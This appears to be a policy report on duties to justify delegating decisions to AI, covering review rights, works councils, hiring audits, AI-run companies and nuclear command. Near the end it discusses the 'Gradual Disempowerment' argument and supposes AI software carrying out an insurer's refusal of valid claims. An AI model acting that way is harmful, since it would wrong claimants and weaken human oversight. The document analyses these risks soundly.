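The bad system does slightly better than the staff did without appeals only if half of the people it wronged appeal and the reviewer catches every error. The good system with no review leaves far fewer errors than any version of the bad one. A right to review is therefore a poor substitute for a system that works, but it is still worth having because, under the good system, it gives 360 people the decisions they were entitled to at modest cost.

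The two shares multiply, so training reviewers does little if hardly anybody appeals. The office could raise the appeal rate by writing to people in plain language and telling them what information it relied on. It could also recheck decisions without waiting for appeals. Michigan's agency learned how often MiDAS was wrong by rechecking the system's findings. Having a person redo 500 randomly chosen refusals every month would soon show whether the office's system was often wrong, including about people who never complain.

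The formula doesn't account for delay. An appeal that succeeds after 90 days still counts as a corrected error, though the claimant may have missed three months' rent. None of the rules in Europe or California expressly suspends a decision while a person reviews it.

### Would a human decide better?

The case for a right to a human decision rests partly on accuracy, because a person can notice circumstances that nobody thought to record, such as a claimant missing an interview because she was in hospital. But many people would want a human to decide even if humans were no more accurate. They want somebody to hear them, give reasons and answer for the result, and they may also want mercy. *The Automated State* (2024), a law review article, describes critics who fear a "relentless" state that exercises its power too perfectly and leaves too little room for human empathy.

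Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examined four possible justifications:

- **Accuracy.** People are often less accurate than a good predictive system, so a right to a human decision can lead to more errors.
- **Participation and reasons.** An agency can let people submit facts and can explain its decisions even if a machine makes them. Human officials, for their part, don't always listen or know their real reasons.
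- **Individual treatment.** Critics complain that a machine judges people by their resemblance to others. Officials rely on generalisations too.
- **Harm to others.** Automated decisions may have bad effects beyond the person concerned, but human decisions can too.

Huq proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. A system is well calibrated if the chances it predicts match how often the outcomes occur. For example, when it gives people a 10 percent chance of defaulting, about 10 percent of them default.

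Huq's objection works well against a right to opt out before the decision. If 30 percent of the county's claimants chose its staff over the good AI system, the staff would get 2,400 of those 30,000 claims wrong and the AI would get 2,100 of the other 70,000 wrong, for a total of 4,500 errors. There would be 3,000 errors without the opt-out, and 2,640 with appeals instead. The claimants who opted out would more than double their risk of a wrong decision, perhaps without knowing it. California's exception for businesses that offer an appeal therefore makes sense where the system is good.

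With the bad system, the opt-out leaves slightly fewer errors (12,900) than appeals do (13,200), though either result would be a disaster for claimants. Which right serves people better therefore depends on the system's accuracy, which someone has to measure first.

Huq's argument is weaker against review after the decision. Suppose a fraud model gives each of 1,000 claimants a 90 percent probability of cheating, and 900 of them are cheating. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it has flagged 100 innocent people. A right to calibration gives those people no grounds for complaint, but a reviewer who phones an employer might clear them. For review to help, humans only have to do better than the machine on the contested cases, where they have information that it didn't.

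That advantage could disappear. An AI system could read the appeal letter, call the employer and reassess the evidence, perhaps more carefully than an overworked official. If tests showed this, the remaining argument for a human reviewer would be that people want someone who can answer for the decision. That argument carries some weight, especially when a state accuses someone of a crime or takes a child into care. It is much weaker for a €300 loan, where most applicants would probably prefer the more accurate answer.

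### Justifying the algorithm first

Green concluded from the survey that agencies should do more than train reviewers better. An agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic body approved it.

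On paper, this meets all five conditions for slowing premature delegation. It covers algorithms that only advise officials, and it applies before the change. It requires evidence of quality, which outsiders can examine, and the agency can't proceed without approval. Canada's scored assessments also come before the change, but they let a department raise the degree of automation by earning points for its paperwork.

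Gathering the evidence need not take much work. Suppose the county runs its AI system on 1,000 old claims, has an experienced caseworker determine the right answers, and compares them with the decisions of the system and the staff. At 15 minutes a claim, this takes 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person. If the staff are wrong about 8 percent of the time and the system 3 percent, the test should find about 80 staff errors and 30 system errors, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. The test would also expose a system that was wrong 15 percent of the time, since it would make about 150 errors. To test its reviewers, the county could slip 100 wrong refusals into their queue and count how many they catch.

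If the system turns out to be good, a seven-week delay for testing leads to about 670 wrong decisions that the system would have avoided. If it is bad, the test prevents 7,000 extra errors, assuming that the county would otherwise have used it for a year. On these figures, the test is worthwhile if there is at least a 9 percent chance that the system is bad. The MiDAS case is a good reason to put the chance at least that high for an untested system.

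The democratic stage is harder to defend. If publishing the evidence, holding hearings and waiting for a vote took a year, delaying a good system would lead to 5,000 more wrong decisions, so the delay would be justified only if the chance of a bad system exceeded 42 percent. The chance could well be that high for an unfamiliar system, but probably not for one that had already passed a test, because the county would have good evidence that it works. A sensible version of Green's proposal would therefore require the test for every consequential system and keep the full public procedure for those that can take away someone's income, liberty or children.

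A council or parliament that approves a system after seeing only the agency's summary could miss a crucial warning, as Australia's cabinet did with Robodebt. Green's proposal would work better if someone outside the agency chose the old claims for the test and published the results.

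## Evidence on whether the duties slow adoption

Court cases show that a duty to justify can stop an AI project, but they don't show how often this happens, because they mostly involve employers who ignored the duty and were sued. Finding out whether duties slow adoption in general requires comparing organisations that have a duty with similar ones that don't. Economists have done this for works councils and unions, mostly studying the adoption of robots and data software rather than AI that makes decisions about people.

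### Works councils, robots and data software

A works council might discourage a company from buying new technology in two ways. Negotiating with it takes time, and once the company has bought a machine that it can't easily resell, the staff can demand a bigger share of the profits. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, looked for this effect in a 2016 survey of German workplaces. In workplaces with a council, 11 percent of respondents said they hadn't considered digital technology at all, compared with 27 percent in workplaces without one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of councils, because most large workplaces have them and large workplaces buy more technology anyway.

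After adjusting for size, industry, workforce and other characteristics, the economists found that respondents at workplaces with a council rated their digital equipment, relative to the rest of their sector, at 5.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.1 at workplaces without one. The gap was statistically significant and remained after they reweighted the two groups to match on all measured characteristics. But it was small and based on respondents' own opinions, and the economists drew no causal conclusion because they couldn't rule out unmeasured differences as the explanation. The two groups did not clearly differ in how seriously they had considered digital technology. That would fit a delay between wanting a tool and having it, but doesn't prove one.

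*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found higher adoption in workplaces with a union, works council or similar body, using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces across the EU. About a quarter had such a body. After adjusting for country, industry, size and other characteristics, these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics. The first difference is fairly large relative to the 7 percent of all workplaces that used robots, while the second is modest relative to the 45 percent that used data analytics. Both are correlations and may not be causal, since a well-run company may listen to its staff and also invest in technology.

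To better isolate the effect of worker representation on adoption, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian rule that gives workers in firms with more than 15 employees the right to set up a representative body. Firms just above and just below that threshold are otherwise much alike, so a jump in adoption there probably comes from representation. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on purchases of robots. The economists warn that the results vary with the technology and the statistical method. The results also apply only to firms with around 15 employees, which are much smaller than a bank or benefits office with hundreds.

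The German and European results can both be true, because the European survey recorded whether a workplace used a technology at all, while the German one measured how well equipped it was compared with its sector. A company with a council might be slightly more likely to start using a technology but slightly slower to expand its use. Neither result supports the idea that councils generally prevent companies from adopting technology.

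### Why a council might help adoption

Belloc and colleagues tested several explanations for their result. Representatives' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work seemed to account for it better than the idea that companies automate to escape strong unions or staff they can't easily dismiss. The link held regardless of how much say the representatives had over dismissals, and past strikes didn't seem to explain it. Staff who don't expect to lose their jobs to a new system have less reason to hide what they know about the work, and more reason to learn the system.

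Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed the employment records of production workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one in a plant without robots, then compared the effect of robots in plants with and without a works council. A council made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at their plant. This protection appeared only where the company could easily have hired replacements, because elsewhere companies kept their staff with or without a council.

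Councils didn't make plants less likely to adopt robots, but plants that had one made better use of them:

- **Equipment.** The share of robots that work behind a safety fence, which are usually the more productive kind, was 17 points higher.
- **Training.** Around the time of installation, the share of workers in training was 14.5 points higher than in plants without a council. Earlier, the difference had been about 5 points.
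- **Productivity.** After installation, value added per worker was about 30 percent higher than in plants without a council. Before the robots arrived, the gap was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

These comparisons cover only about 200 plants, and the economists treat them as descriptive rather than causal.

Their explanation is that a council makes the company cover part of what displaced workers would lose. Suppose a robot would save a company €20,000 a year, but the council can make the company spend €30,000 a year on keeping and retraining staff. The company would not buy that robot, but it would still buy one that saves €100,000 a year. On this account, a duty can favour better machines even if it doesn't require anyone to assess their quality.

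This filter is weak because it measures what a machine is worth to the company. A robot that ruins parts costs its owner money, but software that wrongly refuses insurance claims may save the insurer money, so it might pass the filter more easily than accurate software would.

### AI in German companies

For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026), Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, along with works council members at more than half of them. The share of companies using AI in regular operation rose from 50 to 62 percent. All the companies had a works council, so councils aren't preventing adoption. They could still be slowing it, but the survey can't be used to test that because it includes no companies without a council.

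Part of the rise may also come from changes in the sample. The share of companies using or piloting AI in personnel work rose from 18 to 25 percent overall, but only from 16 to 17 percent among the 160 companies that took part in both years.

The survey is more useful for showing how often councils get to use their rights. In 2025, 53 percent of councils said management involved them in introducing new technology, and 35 percent said it involved them in planning it. Only 17 percent had used their right to bring in an outside expert on AI. The number of companies with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31, and from 2 to 12 among those surveyed twice. Councils and managers also argue about which programs count as AI, and the right to an expert depends on the answer. About half the companies introduced technology without regularly involving the council, and a duty that management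 ignores can slow adoption only if the council enforces it.

Companies can also avoid the councils. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), based on interviews in German companies, describes how requiring a works council's approval can help protect employees, but also how personnel functions end up outside the jurisdiction of local councils. Interviews can show that functions end up there, but not how common it is.

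Much workplace AI use involves no decision by the employer. In a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, Oliver Schlenker, Anita Tisch, Sascha Wischniewski and colleagues (2026) found that 64 percent used AI tools, though only 20 percent used them frequently. According to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, employers did not introduce most of the AI applications that German employees use at work. A works council may have no right to block tools that employees use through private accounts, as the one in Hamburg discovered. For example, a caseworker can paste a claim into a chatbot on a private account and copy out the answer, handing over the judgment without asking anyone.

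### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

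The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test, so two companies can use the same software and only one may have to audit it. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding the result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

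Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. An audit reports impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination rules.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have decided that a fine of up to $1,500 a day is a smaller risk than publishing evidence that someone could use to sue them.

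One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a similar reaction. These anecdotes suggest that even a weakly enforced duty can deter some employers. They don't show whether the tools those employers avoided were biased, or whether their recruiters were fairer than the tools.

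Most employers faced little risk of enforcement under New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's audit of the law's first two years, in which the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

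The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report the tools they use, according to City & State. State agencies had no inventory of AI tools when the Comptroller audited them in 2025.

Figures on fines under Article 22 of the GDPR need the same caution. A low number could mean that companies comply, that they have hired token reviewers or that nobody has complained. Fines also come late, as Uber's did four years after the last incident, so one year's count mostly reflects what companies did long before.

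### Layoffs that nobody blames on AI

Employers in New York State must notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and employers that tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reported that a little more than a year later, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

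It would be surprising if automation played no part in any of these layoffs. In the German survey, 40 percent of the companies that used AI and saw productivity gains said they had used those gains to cut staff. The survey covered different companies under different laws, and some may have cut staff without dismissing anyone. But American employers can dismiss people more easily, and the box covers any automation, including simple software.

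Employers gain little from ticking the box, and doing so could bring bad publicity or a union dispute. They can also honestly call a layoff a restructuring when AI is one of several reasons. The responses are therefore better evidence of what employers will admit than of how AI affects jobs. Because the box only requires disclosure, it wouldn't prevent layoffs even if every employer answered truthfully. But without better answers, the state can't tell whether any future law on AI layoffs is working.

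### What delay costs

A duty can also hold back a good system while people keep making mistakes. In the German survey, 82 percent of the companies that used AI and saw productivity gains said they put the time saved into improving products and eliminating errors. Managers may exaggerate such benefits, but 62 percent of works council members also thought that AI raised productivity. These are opinions rather than measurements, so they suggest that delaying AI means losing real benefits but don't show how large those benefits are.

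Estimating the harm from a delay requires knowing how long the duty delayed a system, how often staff made mistakes in the meantime, and how often the system would have made them. Genz, Belloc, Findeisen and their colleagues measured none of these. The length of the delay is the easiest to find. A French consultation takes up to two months, though Infopro's tools were off for over three.

In the county that decides 100,000 claims a year, staff are wrong 8 percent of the time. A two-month delay to a system that is wrong 3 percent of the time leads to about 830 extra wrong decisions. If the system is wrong 15 percent of the time, the same delay avoids about 1,170, but the extra errors begin in the third month unless someone has used the delay to test the system. Without a test, the delay makes sense only if the chance of a bad system is above 42 percent. The threshold is the same for a year's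 delay, because the errors caused and the errors avoided both grow in proportion to its length.

Some companies drop weak systems without any duty to do so. In the 2025 German survey, 21 companies had abandoned an AI application in personnel work after a pilot, and 40 had abandoned one in IT. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack explain that in quite a few cases the hoped-for benefits didn't appear. A duty to run a trial would add little for companies like these. But a pilot that measures only benefits to the company can miss harm to the people affected, such as good applicants the system wrongly rejects.

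### The projects nobody proposed

Suppose twenty insurers consider letting AI decide claims. Five drop the idea at the first meeting because their lawyers expect a fight with the works council. Ten consult the council and go ahead, and five go ahead without consulting. A survey would find fifteen insurers using AI, and a court might hear about one or two of the five that skipped consultation, but nobody would record the five that gave up.

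If those five would have bought bad systems, the duty protected more customers than the figures show. If they would have bought good ones, their customers are still subject to human assessors' mistakes, which the figures also leave out. The five might appear in the German comparison of similar workplaces as slightly lower adoption, but that comparison couldn't show whether they would have bought good or bad systems.

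Researchers can get at these missing projects by comparing places or companies where the rules differ:

| Rule | How it differs | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity test | Britain dropped it for most data in February 2026, and the EU kept it | Lenders that operate in both, before and after |
| New York's ban on transferring duties to AI | It has covered counties since February 2026 | Counties on either side of the state border |
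| French consultation | It applies from 50 employees | Companies just above and just below 50 |

None of these comparisons is perfect. French companies take on several other duties when they reach 50 employees, so some may avoid growing to that size. If British and French lenders automated at the same rate, the necessity test might be harmless, or lenders might be ignoring it. New York's ban expires in July 2028, which will allow a second comparison. If many counties start to automate soon afterwards, the ban was probably holding them back.

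Adoption rates alone wouldn't show whether a duty had stopped the right projects. Organisations would also have to record which plans they abandoned and why, along with the error rates of their staff and of the proposed system. A regulator could collect these records in confidence, since a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its staff often get decisions wrong.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which runs until September 2028, will combine German company records with new employer surveys to study how works councils affect whether companies adopt AI, what kind they choose and how they use it. Its published outline mentions productivity, skills and job quality, but not the accuracy of decisions about customers. To study that as well, researchers would need companies to measure their staff's error rates before they introduce AI, while the people who know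 the difficult cases still work there.

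## Decisions outside these duties

Some of the most consequential decisions trigger no duty to justify using AI. Data protection law applies only when a decision is about an identifiable person, and labour law only when employees' work changes or ends. Suppose a food company's board asks an AI system where to invest €500 million, and the system recommends leaving the dairy business. If the company then closes three dairies, it has to consult the staff about the closures, but it doesn't have to explain to anyone why it relied on the system or whether the system's earlier recommendations were any good.

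| Decision | Why the duties usually miss it | Who must formally decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company strategy | It concerns markets and products, not an identifiable person | Human directors, in Delaware and Germany |
| Public procurement | Most bidders are companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect | An official or minister |
| Public budgets | They affect whole groups of people at once | Usually an elected body |
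| Military command | The AI Act excludes military systems | A human, for nuclear weapons, under some states' policies |
| The work of a firm that never hired anyone | It has no employees to consult or dismiss | Human directors, if it is a corporation |

Public bodies still need legal authority for what they do. But that rule mostly determines who has to sign a decision, and that person may only be passing on the software's output.

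### A seat that only a person can hold

Company law reserves some offices for human beings. Under the Delaware Code, which governs most large American companies, every director of a corporation must be "a natural person". Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the same of members of the management board, which runs the company, and the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board.

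The rule stops a company from giving an AI system a vote and guarantees that there is someone shareholders can remove and courts can punish. But it doesn't stop the directors from voting for the AI's recommendation every time.

A casebook on the legal teaching platform H2O describes a "safe harbor" in Delaware law for boards that reasonably rely on experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so a board that relied directly on software might not be protected. The board could probably gain that protection by having its finance director present the AI's analysis.

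Directors must inform themselves before approving a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for selling their company after a two-hour meeting in which they relied on a 20-minute talk and didn't read the documents. A board that spent as little time on an AI's half-page summary would risk similar liability. But Delaware soon let companies waive damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did.

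German courts require more of directors. In a 2011 case about legal advice, the Federal Court of Justice held that directors who rely on an adviser must choose someone independent and competent, provide all the facts, and check for themselves whether the answer is plausible. Applied to AI, this rule would come close to requiring meaningful human involvement. But a court normally reviews directors' reliance on advice only after the company has lost money and sued them, so advice that seemed to work goes unexamined.

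The rule does little harm even if AI becomes much better than directors at strategy, because the board may follow the AI's advice. For the same reason, the rule does little to prevent boards from delegating decisions to AI too early.

### A company run by an agent

Delaware may soon allow a company without human management. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) whose daily affairs an AI agent manages. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous businesses will exist anyway, and that courts can reach a registered company more easily than anonymous software abroad. Neither is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the work on the framework with the state.

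The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would work like this:

1. A company or other business entity organised in Delaware applies to a committee to test an AIC within a 30-month programme. The application describes the risks to customers and outsiders, the testing plan and how the applicant would wind the business down.
2. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It must determine whether the applicant has "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a sufficient plan to test, monitor and terminate it.
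3. If it approves, the applicant becomes the AIC's only member, and the AI agent becomes its manager. The law presumes that the agent intended whatever it did, which avoids the problem in the Pintarich case, where a letter counted for nothing because no official had made up his mind.
4. The member must keep the AIC adequately funded. Officials can suspend the test or revoke its approval.

This duty to justify applies to a firm that never hired anyone, before the firm starts operating. It is weaker on quality because the committee judges a testing plan rather than test results. The bill would keep the applications out of public records.

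WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that legal scholars have questioned who would answer for an agent's misconduct. Under Delaware's proposal, the member wouldn't owe the company's debts except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or a failure to fund the company. The law was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) also raised a question about its transparency.

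The larger gap is that few founders would need to apply, because a founder can already set up an ordinary corporation, name herself sole director and let AI agents do all the work. She gets limited liability without having to explain her testing plan to a committee. The AIC mainly adds exemptions from other rules and a clearer legal status for the agent.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital assistant from the government's online portal, as the world's first AI minister. Diella was to work on public procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the president left Diella off the list of the new cabinet. The president instead made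 Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to overturn the "Diella" appointment. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

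The Constitutional Court's announcement, in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), states that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. But the court held that it couldn't review the decrees on Diella, the "virtual minister", because they set no general rule, the members of parliament weren't a party to any conflict between state bodies, and Diella wasn't an office-holder whose eligibility the court could check. The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court called Diella a program without legal capacity, to which the rules on who may be a minister don't apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

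The ruling protects the office, since no contract is valid merely because Diella approved it, but it leaves open how much of the work Diella may do. In 2025 an IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", but the government now plans a larger role for it. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Diella would oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency adds that humans will still make the decisions. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella in procurement.

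If Diella drafts a specification for hospital scanners that only one of five possible suppliers can meet, the official who signs the contract has only one bid to choose from. If the excluded suppliers were individuals, the SCHUFA reasoning might help them, because Diella's specification settled the outcome. Procurement isn't on the AI Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, although DW describes systems like Diella as high-risk under the Act. The Act also doesn't yet bind Albania.

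Albania could measure whether Diella helps by tracking the share of contracts that attract a single bid. Rama said that share was 23 percent in Albania in 2025, against 32.3 percent in the EU. A rise after Diella began work on specifications would be an early warning.

The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her image and voice for Diella and wants €1 million, DW reports. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* mentions corruption investigations involving Diella's creators.

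### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

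These commitments have little legal force. The two international statements are political promises rather than treaties. The American provision is in a statute, but it states a policy and gives nobody a right to sue, and a later Congress could repeal it.

The word "informing" matters most in the 2022 promise, as a 1983 false alarm shows. On 26 September that year, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed none. Sunlight on clouds had caused the satellite error.

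Petrov could overrule the machine because he had information that hadn't come from it. If an AI system combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into one figure, such as a 97 percent probability of attack, an officer with the same authority would have little independent information with which to question it. A leader with perhaps ten minutes to decide would have even less. AI might well recognise false alarms better than a tired officer, so banning it from early warning could be a mistake. A better rule would require that decision-makers always see at least one source that no AI has processed.

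### Handing over in small steps

A handover may also escape the duties because no single step is large enough to trigger them. Dismissal law, for example, does not cover posts that an employer leaves unfilled. Suppose a city's AI system drafts a budget with 1,000 lines, and officials change 200 of them in the first year, 100 in the second and 50 in the third. Council members still vote on the budget every year, so the formal procedure is unchanged. Officials may be making fewer changes because the AI has improved or because they are checking its drafts less carefully, but in either case there is no identifiable date on which the city handed over its budget.

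Small steps toward replacing human decision-makers with AI can be hard to reverse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detector. After its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies done without it was 22.4 percent. The drop is consistent with doctors losing skills they no longer practise, though other changes at the clinics may explain part of it.

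Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power:

1. **Economies and states currently serve people fairly well, but not automatically.** This is true of some states and plainly false of others. The argument only needs there to be something to lose.
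2. **Two things keep them that way.** People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that needs its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy and content. Norway is a partial counterexample, since its oil money has not made it neglect its voters, although it was a stable democracy before it found oil.
3. **If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.** Pensioners suggest otherwise, because they do no paid work and many governments still court them. But those governments depend on other people's work, so no country has yet tested what happens when they don't need anyone's.
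4. **AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively.** An insurer that profits from refusing valid claims has to find assessors willing to refuse them, and some will object. Software may not. Developers can train models to refuse such instructions too, but the insurer can then shop around for one that complies.
5. **The failures reinforce each other.** Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which weakens the rules on AI. The effect can also run the other way. New York's ban and the dockworkers' contract both came from people who reacted to automation by using the power they still had.
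6. **The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and with it an existential catastrophe.** This is the largest leap. It needs the drift to go uncorrected in most countries for a long time, though people would have AI advisers of their own to help them notice it.

The argument is more convincing about dependence than about permanence. It doesn't assume that the AI is badly designed, because each system can do what its owner wants while the owners together produce a result nobody chose. Most duties to justify apply to one decision or one employer at a time, so they could all work perfectly and still fail to address that result.

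AI companies may be the furthest along in handing decisions to AI. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code isn't the same as deciding what to build, but an engineer who reads less of the code has less information for making that decision.

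### The dispute of November 2026

A disagreement among AI company leaders about surrendering decisions to AI became public on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told an interviewer in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. Amodei has also said that in many cases "we do want to stay in charge", even though people may make worse decisions than AI.

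Anthropic's rivals had already spoken up without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the belief in a coming handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone in those circles thinks a handover would be good.

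Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). According to the Straits Times, Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

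The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest, since none of these leaders proposes that AI should govern and all of them sell systems that make decisions. Supporters of handing over some decisions argue that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. That is a good argument for driving, because anyone can count crashes, but it doesn't apply to a city budget, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

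Amodei's distinction between AI that governs and AI that performs tasks is sensible but hard to apply to small steps, because drafting a budget and making each later revision are all tasks. Wang's and Altman's statements are no easier to apply, because neither specifies which decisions people must keep.

### What it would cost to extend the duties

Procurement is the easiest case. EU law already makes public buyers give losing bidders reasons and wait at least ten days before signing most large contracts, so that those bidders can go to court first. A legislature could also require buyers to disclose anything software drafted or scored, along with the software's test results. Because the waiting period already exists, the main drawback would be more lawsuits. Bidders are well informed and have money at stake, but they won't complain about a specification that suits all of them and wastes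 public funds.

A duty that applies only to large changes needs a rule that adds up small ones. EU merger law treats deals between the same companies within two years as one, so that they can't avoid scrutiny by buying a business in parts. Suppose a duty applied when software took over 25 percent of an insurer's claims decisions in a year. An insurer that moved 10 percent a year would avoid the duty unless the rule counted three years together. The insurer would have to record which decisions its software made, and there would be disputes about how to measure the percentage.

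Fitness to decide company strategy is much harder to prove, because there is no equivalent of the county's test on 1,000 old claims. Suppose an AI system picks good acquisitions 70 percent of the time and the board 50 percent. Showing the difference reliably would take about 90 decisions from each, which would take 30 years at a company that buys three businesses a year. A duty to prove fitness would therefore produce little besides paperwork.

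A company or city can test whether it could still manage without its AI system. For example, a city's budget office could prepare a tenth of the budget without AI each year. If the whole budget used to take 20 people three months, this would take one person six months. In Germany, a company's supervisory board must already list the kinds of transaction that need its consent, and it could add handing major investment decisions to AI. That would cost almost nothing, but the board's duty is to the company, so it might not object to a system that harmed only outsiders.

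Delaware could require approval whenever AI agents run the daily business of a company without staff, even if it has a human director, so that a founder couldn't avoid the rule by appointing one. But this would also cover thousands of one-person businesses that use agents for bookkeeping and orders, and a committee with ten voting members couldn't read their applications in 30 days. A threshold based on assets or turnover would exempt most of them, though an agent-run firm can grow past it quickly.
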